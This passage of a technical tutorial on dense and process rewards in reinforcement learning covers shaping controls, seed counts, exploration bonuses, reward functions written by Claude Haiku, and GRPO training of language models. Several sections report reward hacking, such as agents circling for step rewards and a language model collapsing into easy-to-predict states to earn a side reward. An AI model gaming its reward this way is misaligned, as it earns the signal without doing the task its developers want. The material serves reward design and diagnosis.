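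Because of the myopic exploration gap, the designer should also check how many moves an agent that already collects every other reward must still learn to reach the goal. After square 9, three moves remain. The agent finds the goal about once in 129 episodes if it has no preference among actions at those squares, but only about once in 129,000 if it prefers a wrong action at all three. If a controlled test shows that agents get stuck on this last stretch, another breadcrumb at square 11 would leave them only one move from the goal.

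## Testing whether a dense reward is helping

Even a careful design like the maze's depends on assumptions about how the agent explores, so the designer still has to test it by training agents. A rising training curve is weak evidence that the dense reward helps, because the agent might have improved without the added rewards or might be collecting them without getting better at the task. A better test compares at least three versions of the task: one with the original sparse reward, one with the dense reward, and a control that gives rewards as often as the dense version but provides no information about the route. The learning settings, the number of environment steps and the handling of time limits stay the same across all versions.

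### Scores and controls

All versions must be scored by the same measure, taken from the original task. Their returns are not comparable because the dense version's return includes the added reward terms. In one task in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), a return of 100 means success under the sparse reward, but the dense return also includes shaping rewards and fuel costs. A lower return under the sparse reward doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. The program should check whether the agent reaches the goal in separate evaluation episodes without exploration noise. It should also log successes with the noise on, since these determine how often the agent gets data about the goal.

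A test of a dense reward should score training speed and final performance separately. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to turn a crystal to a target orientation. A dense reward sped up training, but over five runs, agents with a sparse reward did equally well by the end. A designer who compared them only halfway through training would have thought the dense reward produced better agents.

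For the maze with three breadcrumbs worth 0.1 each, a suitable control gives a reward of 0.1 on moves 3, 6 and 9, wherever the agent is. Reaching the goal takes at least 12 moves, so every episode includes all three rewards and every policy's return rises by 0.3. If the breadcrumbs work because of where they lie, agents should learn faster with them than with the control. The control may even do worse than the sparse reward, because if Q-values start at zero, the added rewards make actions the agent has tried look better than those it hasn't, which discourages exploration. Breadcrumbs have this side effect too, and the control helps to measure it.

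### How many runs

Two runs of the same program can end very differently if they start from different *seeds*, the numbers that initialise the random number generator. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds and Δ is the difference the designer wants to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs about

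$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. For a σ of 5 percentage points, *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) gives 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Dense rewards often make a much bigger difference than that, but σ can be bigger too. If some runs solve the task and others fail completely, σ may be 40 points, and detecting a gain of 20 points then takes 63 runs.

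A few runs can't reliably show how large σ is. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained several algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. But in two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

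Rare failures are even easier to miss. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found that about 5% of DQN agents did very badly in a small navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance of including none of these agents. For this task, it took about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

Failed runs belong in the results because a distracting reward can cause agents to get stuck. Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs and can therefore hide a failure rate of up to 25%. Patterson and colleagues warn against using it this way. Showing every run's score and reporting the share that failed, with a confidence interval, is more informative. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson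 interval, which ranges from 0 to 7.1% for an event that never occurs in 50 runs. For no failures in ten runs, the same formula gives an upper limit of 28%.

### An experiment with a hidden path

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, ran a test much like this one. In their main task, an invisible path leads from the start to a visible goal. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode of up to 128 moves but changes for the next one, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember which squares were safe. The researchers compared four rewards:

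- **Sparse:** 1 for reaching the goal.
- **Aligned:** the goal reward plus 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.
- **Distractor:** the goal reward plus 0.1/128, or about 0.0008, for each return to a square the agent has already visited.
- **Penalty:** the goal reward minus 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path.

They trained PPO agents with six kinds of network: two older designs that carry a memory from step to step (GRU and LSTM), three newer ones (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2), and one with no memory. Each combination of network and reward had ten seeds and 20 million steps. The table shows the percentage of evaluation episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the evaluations.

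| Network | Sparse | Aligned | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| RetNet | 16 | 75 | 7 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 67 | 2 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| no memory | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The aligned reward and the distractor are both frequent, but the aligned reward more than quadrupled RetNet's success rate, while the distractor cut it by more than half. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 10 points, so ten seeds are plenty to detect differences this large. The benefit also depends on the network, as the aligned reward added 59 points for RetNet, 12 for LSTM and nothing for the network that can't remember the path. A designer should therefore run the test with the agent that will do the task, since a good reward can look useless with an agent that can't use the information.

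Malegaonkar and colleagues call the distractor "density-matched", but it matches the aligned reward only in frequency. Each distractor reward is 1/128 the size of an aligned one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which behavior is rewarded from the effect of the reward's size. Raising the distractor to 0.1 wouldn't have worked, because an agent walking back and forth could then have collected over 12 per episode, compared with 1 for the goal. Lowering the aligned reward to 0.0008 would have made the comparison fairer. The distractor also isn't neutral, because it rewards retracing steps instead of searching. The results show that a frequent reward can do harm even if it totals less than 0.1 per episode, but they don't show what an uninformative reward would do.

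Such small rewards matter to PPO even though, like softmax exploration, it can react to the size of a difference. This may be because many PPO implementations rescale their estimates of how much better an action did than expected. While no other reward arrives, the rescaling makes a tiny reward as influential as a large one.

Another of their tasks changes only when the reward arrives. The agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order, and the episode ends at the first mistake. One version gives a reward of 0.1 immediately for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. GRU repeated the whole sequence in 91% of episodes with immediate rewards and 90% with delayed ones, LSTM in 91% with both, and GatedDeltaNet in 35% and 33%. The other networks almost never succeeded with either. This fits the effective-horizon calculation, in which giving partial credit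 at the end was as good as giving it along the way.

The harmful rewards did less damage in a second grid world, where the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time. GRU, LSTM and RetNet did no better than guessing with the sparse reward, the distractor or the penalty. GatedDeltaNet scored 76% with the sparse reward, 73% with the distractor and 68% with the penalty, and Mamba-2 scored 86%, 74% and 79%. The standard deviation was around 20 points, so a test with ten seeds can reliably detect only differences of about 25 points, and a moderate effect is still possible. The researchers didn't test an aligned reward in this world.

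### Why a small penalty stopped learning

With the penalty, every agent in the hidden-path task ended with a success rate of zero. The penalty for a fall is about 0.008, so trying an unknown square is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of reaching the goal by at least 0.8 percentage points. Trying a square easily meets that threshold for an agent that can remember and use what it finds. But an untrained agent gains almost nothing from the information and is still penalized for the fall, so PPO makes such moves less likely. Eventually the agent wanders among squares it has already found to be safe until time runs out. It earns zero, its value network correctly predicts zero, and no action does better than expected, so the policy stops changing.

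The training logs fit this account. Falls per episode dropped to zero, and episodes always lasted the full 128 moves. The agents still chose quite randomly, but only among safe moves, so a designer who looked just at the policy's entropy would have thought they were still exploring.

The penalty lowers the best achievable return for an agent that has to find the path, because it will sometimes fall while searching. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable, but that is true only if the agent already knows the path. Even with the penalty, searching is better than giving up. With an added reward for novelty, agents using GatedDeltaNet fell seven times per episode and reached the goal 63% of the time. Under the penalty reward, that behavior would give a return of about 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58, compared with 0 for staying safe.

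Sowerby and colleagues note that penalizing every move, not just exploratory ones, can instead speed up exploration because it makes initial value estimates of zero optimistic.

In the second grid world, a penalty of 1/845 per move didn't stop learning. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a place where the agent could stay without penalty, but according to their appendix, it could choose a "done" action any number of times without penalty. A more likely explanation is that success there is common from the start. Even a walk of 50 moves adds up to a penalty of only 0.06, while a guess at the junction earns 0.5 on average. Before adding a penalty, a designer can make the same comparison using the success rate of an untrained agent.

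### Exploration bonuses as a repair

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which makes an agent's exploration less myopic. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two. The first, *E3B*, pays

$$b = \phi(o)^\top C^{-1}\phi(o),$$

where φ(o) is a list of features of the current observation and C is a matrix that records the features seen so far in the episode. If every square had its own feature, the bonus could be 1 for the first visit to a square, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The agent therefore gets some bonus at every step.

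The second, *NovelD*, measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to match its output, so the second network's error is largest on observations it has rarely been trained on. NovelD gives a bonus when this error rises from one observation to the next, but only the first time the agent encounters the new observation in an episode. The researchers multiplied both bonuses by 0.03 and added them to the reward. Each cell below gives the success rate in the hidden-path task with E3B, then with NovelD.

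| Network | Sparse | Aligned | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 18 / 18 | 18 / 26 | 18 / 18 | 17 / 13 |
| LSTM | 17 / 19 | 18 / 26 | 18 / 19 | 17 / 13 |
| RetNet | 56 / 53 | 61 / 78 | 55 / 53 | 55 / 57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 63 / 59 | 65 / 82 | 62 / 57 | 58 / 59 |
| Mamba-2 | 34 / 30 | 31 / 44 | 34 / 29 | 31 / 25 |
| no memory | 0 / 4 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

For the networks with memory, either bonus removes almost all the harm from the distractor and the penalty. But with the aligned reward, E3B lowers success by 8 to 14 points for four of the five networks and makes little difference for GatedDeltaNet. NovelD lowers success for GRU but raises it by 15 points for GatedDeltaNet.

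The size of the bonuses may explain the difference. Under the sparse reward, E3B's bonus was about 0.02 per step, or 2.6 over a full episode, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. NovelD's bonus was about a tenth as large. Neither bonus is potential-based, so both can change the best policy. When the researchers raised the E3B multiplier from 0.03 to 0.1, the success rate of two networks after five million steps fell from about 22% to zero, although they tried only one seed for each.

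They also argue that a bonus doesn't need to outweigh the penalty for a fall, since NovelD's average bonus per step was only 0.3 times that penalty. But NovelD gives a bonus on only some steps. If it did so on one step in ten, each bonus would be about three times the penalty, so the average doesn't show that individual bonuses were smaller than the penalty.

Their evidence on timing is also unclear. They report that agents without a bonus never reached the goal under the penalty, while agents with one first reached it after 337 to 9,376 steps. But the agents collected 8,192 steps before their first update, so if the step counts are right, nearly all of those first successes came before the bonus could have affected behaviour.

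In the second grid world, E3B raised the success rate from 50% to 92% for GRU and from 50% to 98% for LSTM. But the averages don't show that some runs did poorly. RetNet averaged 79% with NovelD, but its ten runs ranged from 53% to 99%. E3B reduced the number of Mamba-2 runs with a success rate above 60% from nine to seven.

Given these results, a bonus is reasonable to try when an agent has stopped reaching new places, but it is a poor default when the dense reward already works. A designer can check whether a bonus helps by training agents with and without it under both the sparse and the dense reward. How far the results generalise is uncertain, because all the agents used PPO in small worlds with hidden information, and only one world had all four rewards. The aligned reward, like the path reward in the binary tree, requires the designer to know the route.

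### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask a language model to write the reward code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 simulated tasks, then trained PPO agents with them. They describe three kinds of failure. The first is *reward flooding*, in which frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. In other cases, the model misunderstood the environment, for example by treating the action "turn left" as a move to the left. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to guide the agent.

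To detect these problems, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes. They treated an average return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% as a sign of flooding. If both were below 0.1, the rewards were probably too weak. The model then received its code, the results and any warnings, and revised the function up to three times. The table shows final success rates (%) on four MiniGrid tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

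| Task | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2 | 58 | 98 | 100 |
| KeyCorridor | 12 | 31 | 87 | 29 |
| LavaGap | 64 | 38 | 54 | 63 |
| FourRooms | 27 | 20 | 23 | 18 |

In LavaGap, the revised rewards did better than the unrevised ones but no better than having no added reward. In FourRooms, every set of added rewards, including the one written by a person, had a lower average than the original reward alone.

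In one DoorKey run, the first draft of the reward function gave one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, so holding it for 100 steps gave as much reward as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. After the model removed the per-step reward and rewarded progress across the room, the success rate rose to 67%. It reached 99% after two more revisions and full training.

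Extra training doesn't explain the gains from revision. Revision involved training for up to 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, but agents with no added reward reached a success rate of only 5% in DoorKey and 13% in KeyCorridor after 4,500 episodes. Better instructions explain more of the gains. When Wang and colleagues gave three language models a full description of the environment and warnings about common mistakes from the start, revision changed the average success rate by between −6 and +16 points. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

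The rule for flooding also raises false alarms. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but hasn't yet found the goal, can have a high return and a low success rate too. In a small test with three seeds, turning the rule off raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The rule failed completely for simulated running robots. They have no success signal, so the program recorded every episode as a failure, the warning appeared in every round, and the model removed useful parts of the reward. For one robot, the return was 525 with the changed reward and 882 with the original reward over the same number of episodes.

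Testing a system in which a model writes the reward function requires several reward functions as well as several seeds. In DoorKey, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points among agents trained with the same function, but 47.5 among agents trained with different functions from the same model. Running ten seeds with one function is enough to judge that function, but it gives little information about how well the next one the model writes will work.

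### Finding the cause of a bad result

A low success rate can mean that the rewards favour the wrong behaviour or that the agent never found the behaviour they favour. If the task is small enough to solve exactly, the designer can tell these apart by calculating the best policy under those rewards. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) does this for a grid with a rewarded pit near the start and a goal further away. The agent learned to go to the pit, which was worth about 4.0, even though going to the goal was worth 6.38. The rewards favoured the goal, so the problem was exploration.

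In larger tasks, watching a few episodes often helps. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) describes a drawer-opening task in which an expert-written reward function gave a robot credit for moving its gripper closer to the handle. The gripper could end up pushing against the handle from the outside, which made the drawer hard to open, and someone looking only at the return would not see this.

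| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises, but success stays flat | The agent is collecting added rewards, or it has learned only the first part of the task | Split the return by source, watch some episodes, and see whether success rises with more training |
| Return and success both stay near zero | The first reward is too far away, or the code never pays it | Count how often random play earns each reward, then add a closer one |
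| Success is lower than with the sparse reward | One of the added rewards is a distraction | Remove the rewards one at a time |
| Episodes run to the time limit, and the agent stops making risky moves | A cost is discouraging exploration | Remove the cost, or add a small exploration bonus |
| The dense reward and the uninformative control do equally well | The rewards don't help the agent choose between actions, or it can't use what they teach | Check which actions the rewards favour, then try an agent with more memory |
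| Some seeds solve the task and others fail | Success depends on lucky early discoveries | Run more seeds and compare when each run first reached the goal |
| The best policy under the new rewards misses the goal | The rewards have changed the task | Reduce them, pay them only once, or use a potential |
| The best policy reaches the goal, but the agent doesn't | The agent isn't exploring enough | Measure how often its noisy policy reaches the goal, then move the rewards closer together |
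| An exploration bonus lowers success | The bonus competes with a reward that already works | Compare its total per episode with the goal reward, then reduce it or turn it off |
| The dense reward speeds up learning, but final success is the same | The sparse reward is enough, given more time | Compare the training time saved with the risk of changing the task |

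## Intermediate rewards in training language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a maths or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right. The model explores by sampling tokens from its own output probabilities, which is myopic exploration, as in PPO.

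An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, while a *process reward* scores intermediate steps, such as the lines of a proof or the commands an agent runs on a computer. Adding process rewards raises the same problems as placing breadcrumbs in a grid, but the model has already learned a lot before this training starts, and the usual training method compares several attempts at the same problem.

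### When every attempt in a group fails

That method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model makes G attempts at a problem, and attempt i, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \epsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

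Suppose G is 8. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives this probability as 66% for p = 0.05 and G = 8, and 92% for p = 0.01. Doubling the group to 16 attempts lowers the first figure to 44% but takes twice the compute. An average success rate can also hide useless groups. If a model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, its average is 5%, but every group is useless because its attempts either all succeed or all fail.

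How serious this problem is depends on pretraining. A uniformly random agent would almost never write a correct solution, but Hu and colleagues found that the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 76% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 on a single attempt. On Hu and colleagues' own longer tasks, it solved only 3%, partly because about half of its attempts reached the limit on text length before it submitted an answer.

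Long tasks are hard even for a capable model because errors accumulate. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time succeeds in 61% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8%, and at 90% in 0.5%. The number of decisions the model is likely to get wrong matters much more than the number of tokens.

### Why lucky successes may not help

The model may learn nothing even from a group that contains a success. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each problem gives the model a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in order. The model can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation on the list comes next. It receives a reward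 only if the final state is right.

For short lists, outcome rewards are provably enough. For lists longer than a certain limit, the untrained model is right about once in d attempts, where d is the number of possible states, and the gradient (the direction and size of the update) shrinks exponentially with the list length L. Huang and colleagues call this an *exponentially flat region*. With 96 states, about 8% of groups of eight would contain a success and so have nonzero advantages. But nearly all of those successes would be lucky guesses, which provide almost no information about which operations were right.

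The formula behind this result also explains how a model can get past the flat region. Let Δ be the difference between the probability of the correct next state and that of an unrelated one. Under some technical conditions, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$:

| Δ | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
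| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At Δ = 0.5, only the five-step problems provide a usable signal. Training on them improves a skill that the longer problems also need, so Δ rises there too, and first the 15-step problems and then the 45-step ones start to contribute. (For a given model, Δ is somewhat lower on longer lists, which the table ignores.) If the next length is much greater, the model almost masters the short problems before the long ones provide any signal. The factor 1 − Δ is then tiny, and progress stalls for a long time.

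In an experiment with 96 states, a model trained only on 5-step problems learned them, while models trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems made almost no progress. Training on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems let the model move on to the longer ones. With a mixture of 5- and 35-step problems, success on the longer ones stayed near zero. The theorem assumes that the order of the operations affects the result, but in this experiment it doesn't.

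Huang and colleagues also used GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, to train real language models to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached over 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. When models trained on mixtures with small steps in difficulty, accuracy rose on one length after another, including the longest. With large steps, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. For the larger of the two models, though, the mixture with large steps went up to 18 digits and the mixture with small steps only to 10, so step size wasn't the only difference between the mixtures.

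Training on problems of mixed difficulty works like Xu and colleagues' hallway with goals at different distances. It adds no reward, so it can't create a distraction. But it requires easier problems that use the same skill, and the theory covers only problems that differ in length.

Supervised training with the correct next state at every step also gets past the flat region. But this training is closer to a demonstration than to a process reward, because the model receives the right answer at each step and always continues from a correct state.

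### Rewarding partial progress: TEV

Many long tasks have no suitable series of easier tasks leading up to them. Hu and colleagues instead built 1,170 tasks in which a program can measure partial progress. Each task generator creates a complete, correct result, such as a clean database of a shop's sales, and then derives messy input files from it. Since the program has the correct result of every stage, it can grade the agent's files after each turn.

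The grade Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum over parts of the task. In the database task, these include the table structure, the sales records and the summary figures. The score for each part is capped by the lowest score among the parts it depends on, so a correct total calculated from wrong records earns nothing. The reward for a whole attempt is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T), \qquad \lambda = 0.25,$$

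where the first term is 1 if the agent submits a fully correct result and 0 otherwise.

To see how much information the outcome reward misses, Hu and colleagues took 12 versions of the database task and graded eight attempts at each by the untrained Qwen3.8-27B and eight by a trained version. None of the 192 attempts earned the outcome reward, so all 24 groups would have had zero advantages. But Φ varied within every group. In one group from the trained model, two attempts submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of space, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

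Suppose eight failed attempts end with Φ at 0.05, 0.05, 0.26, 0.26, 0.69, 0.69, 0.78 and 1. The GRPO formula gives advantages from −1.25 for the worst two to 1.56 for the best, so the model can learn from the group even though none of them passed.

This is also why Φ isn't set to zero at the end, even though policy-invariant shaping requires it. Without that partial credit, all failures would again earn the same reward. But keeping it changes the objective. A pass always earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, yet a less reliable model can still have a higher average reward. For example, a model that passes 10% of the time and whose failures end at Φ = 0.9 averages 0.33, while one that passes 20% of the time and whose failures end at Φ = 0.05 averages only 0.26. It therefore makes sense to choose the final model by its pass rate, although Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible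 only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

They compared several rewards by training a model with 9 billion parameters and testing it on 18 long computing and maths tasks:

| Reward | Average score | Solved per attempt | Solved within five attempts | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
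| progress, compared at the same turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| progress, compared across whole attempts | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Φ itself paid at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

The clearest benefit of intermediate rewards is that they save computing time. The training program discards groups of attempts with identical rewards and generates new ones, so training with an outcome reward wastes many attempts before each update. The evidence for better final performance is weaker, because the rise from 6% to 11% is one more task out of 18 and the recipe used a single seed.

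The last row of the table shows the result of a common mistake, rewarding the agent with Φ itself instead of the change in Φ. The agent is then rewarded again on every turn it spends in a good state. With this reward, more attempts ran out of space before submitting.

Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B. Its success rate per attempt on 18 tasks from the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 4% to 10%. They report that the progress reward beat the outcome reward by more on this model than on the smaller one. But they give test scores for each reward only for the smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the progress reward and how much from the new tasks.

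### A small added reward that ruined training

Hu and colleagues warn that an added reward can be dangerous in a group where every attempt fails, because λ then has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward, however small, into a full-sized learning signal, so in the example with eight failures, the advantages would be the same if λ were 0.0025 instead of 0.25.

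Their warning is based on experiments in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). The agents were language models doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, with up to 50 steps per task. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. A success earned a reward of 10, and the added rewards could total at most 1% of that.

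Every run that kept this reward and the usual GRPO normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to 100%, episodes ran to the time limit, and success fell to about zero. According to Wang, when every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this small reward, so the model learned to stay where observations were easy to predict. It then succeeded less often, which created more groups in which only the prediction reward mattered. Lowering the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

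The table shows success rates near the end of training for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Added reward | Change to GRPO | Success |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 49.5% |
| prediction | none | 1.0% |
| prediction | drop groups in which all attempts fail | 39.6% |
| prediction | don't divide by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| none | don't divide by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| random, with similar variance | none | 23.4% |
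| improvement in prediction accuracy | none | 28.1% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse and the recovery are far too large to be noise. Removing the division made the prediction reward harmless, but the agent did equally well without that reward. The random reward hurt performance a lot but didn't cause a collapse, probably because the agent could not earn more of it.

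The division has to be removed before the agent collapses. When Wang removed it after an agent had collapsed, success was still zero at all 11 later checks, because the agent no longer had any successes to learn from.

A cap on the total of the intermediate rewards, like the one for the maze, therefore doesn't protect an agent trained with GRPO.

Hu and colleagues argue that their reward is safe only because Φ measures real progress. That is plausible, but there may be a second reason. Their detailed training recipe subtracts the group's average and doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation, although it refers to the formula that includes the division. If they left the division out, they made the same change that prevented the collapse in Wang's experiments. Training with Φ both with and without the division would show which explanation matters more.

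### The case for rewarding each step

An outcome reward treats every step of an attempt alike. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute GRPO's poor results on tasks with many turns to the model learning flawed steps that happened to occur in successful attempts, and that many add step-level rewards for this reason. Over enough attempts, a harmful step should appear more often in failures than in successes, so the error averages out, but this can take a lot of data.

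Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding each step by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. They estimate this chance by having a second model, the *prover*, finish the solution many times. If the prover succeeds in 20% of its attempts before a step and 40% after it, the step's reward is 0.2. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 55% gets a reward of −0.05, even though the prover is then more likely to succeed than it was after the first step.

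How useful the reward is depends on the prover. If the model acts as its own prover, the reward adds no new information, because ordinary training already estimates how much each step helps the model. A very strong prover can solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so in both cases every step earns about zero. The best prover succeeds after some of the model's steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

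In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues report that these rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as it was with outcome rewards and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automated process rewards had raised accuracy by only 1–2%. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with a very large number of attempts, which suggests that the rewards improved exploration as well as speeding up learning from successes.

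In terms of potential-based shaping, the prover's chance of success is the potential, and each step earns the change in it. Over a complete solution, these changes add up to the final result (0 or 1) minus the prover's chance at the start. If each step also received credit for all later progress, the total would contain the same information as the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only for its own progress, in addition to the usual credit for the outcome. The benefit therefore depends on whether changes in the prover's chance of success correctly indicate which steps help.

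### The case that outcome rewards are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes need not require much more data than learning from step rewards. Suppose we have n recorded attempts of H steps each, and we know only the total reward of each attempt. We can look for a step reward function whose sums best match those totals, then use it to train a policy. For any policy π, the error in its estimated return is at most on the order of

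$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the recorded data include it. The bound grows only polynomially with H. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task requires at most about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

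C measures almost the same thing as the exploration radius in the myopic exploration gap, and it can be very large. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. If a good policy always writes a certain solution and the model that generated the data writes it once in 10,000 attempts, C is at least 10,000. The theorem still holds, since learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, but it doesn't show how to obtain the data if the model almost never writes a good solution.

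Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage under any policy is a valid process reward, while using the Q-value can lead to a worse policy. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' view that progress is a better reward than the chance of success. The two papers differ on which policy to use because Jia and colleagues aim to preserve the best solution, which works with any policy, while Setlur and colleagues aim to make learning faster, which works only with some.

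### Which problem a process reward solves

Much of the dispute comes from using the term "process reward" for solutions to different problems. The theorem by Jia and colleagues is about *credit assignment*, or working out which steps caused a result. It doesn't contradict the results on flat regions or failed groups, where the difficulty is getting informative data at all.

Some methods can help only with credit assignment. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to tell the steps of successful attempts from those of failed ones and rewards steps that look like part of a success. The method provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but it needs successes to learn from. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) divides the score of a finished text among its parts according to their contribution.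 If all the attempts at a problem have the same score, dividing it doesn't show which attempt came closest to succeeding.

The partial credit in TEV addresses exploration because failures closer to success earn more reward. *ExpRL* (2026) also gives dense rewards, using a language model to compare either the full solution or each part of it with a reference solution. In that study, three ways of turning the step scores into advantages gave similar results, whereas in Wang's experiments, removing one division determined whether training collapsed. The exact calculation may matter less if the reward tracks real progress, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

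Other objections concern errors in the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are reliable if the program that checks answers is trustworthy, whereas a learned model that scores steps can be biased, and the model in training may exploit its mistakes. Zhang adds that a reward model trained on complete texts may misjudge partial ones because they are unlike anything in its training data. *RSPO* (2026) warns that process rewards can conflict with the outcome. Making the rewards more accurate doesn't always remove this conflict. In Wang's experiments, a program checked every prediction against what actually happened, but the scores measured how well the model predicted, not how well it did the task.

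Before adding a process reward, a developer can sample a few hundred attempts at each problem from the starting model and check them with the outcome reward:

- If some problems have no successes, the model needs easier related problems or credit for partial progress. Redistributing the outcome reward won't help with those problems.
- If successes are common but training is slow, credit assignment is the more likely problem, and rewarding progress under a suitable prover is worth testing against outcome rewards with the same computing budget.
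- If successes occur at about the rate of lucky guessing, the developer should read some of them, because the reward may be reinforcing faulty reasoning.

During training, the developer should log the share of groups in which every attempt fails. In two of Wang's collapsed runs, that share rose to 100% and stayed there. If the share rises while the process reward improves, the model is probably learning to earn that reward without solving the task.
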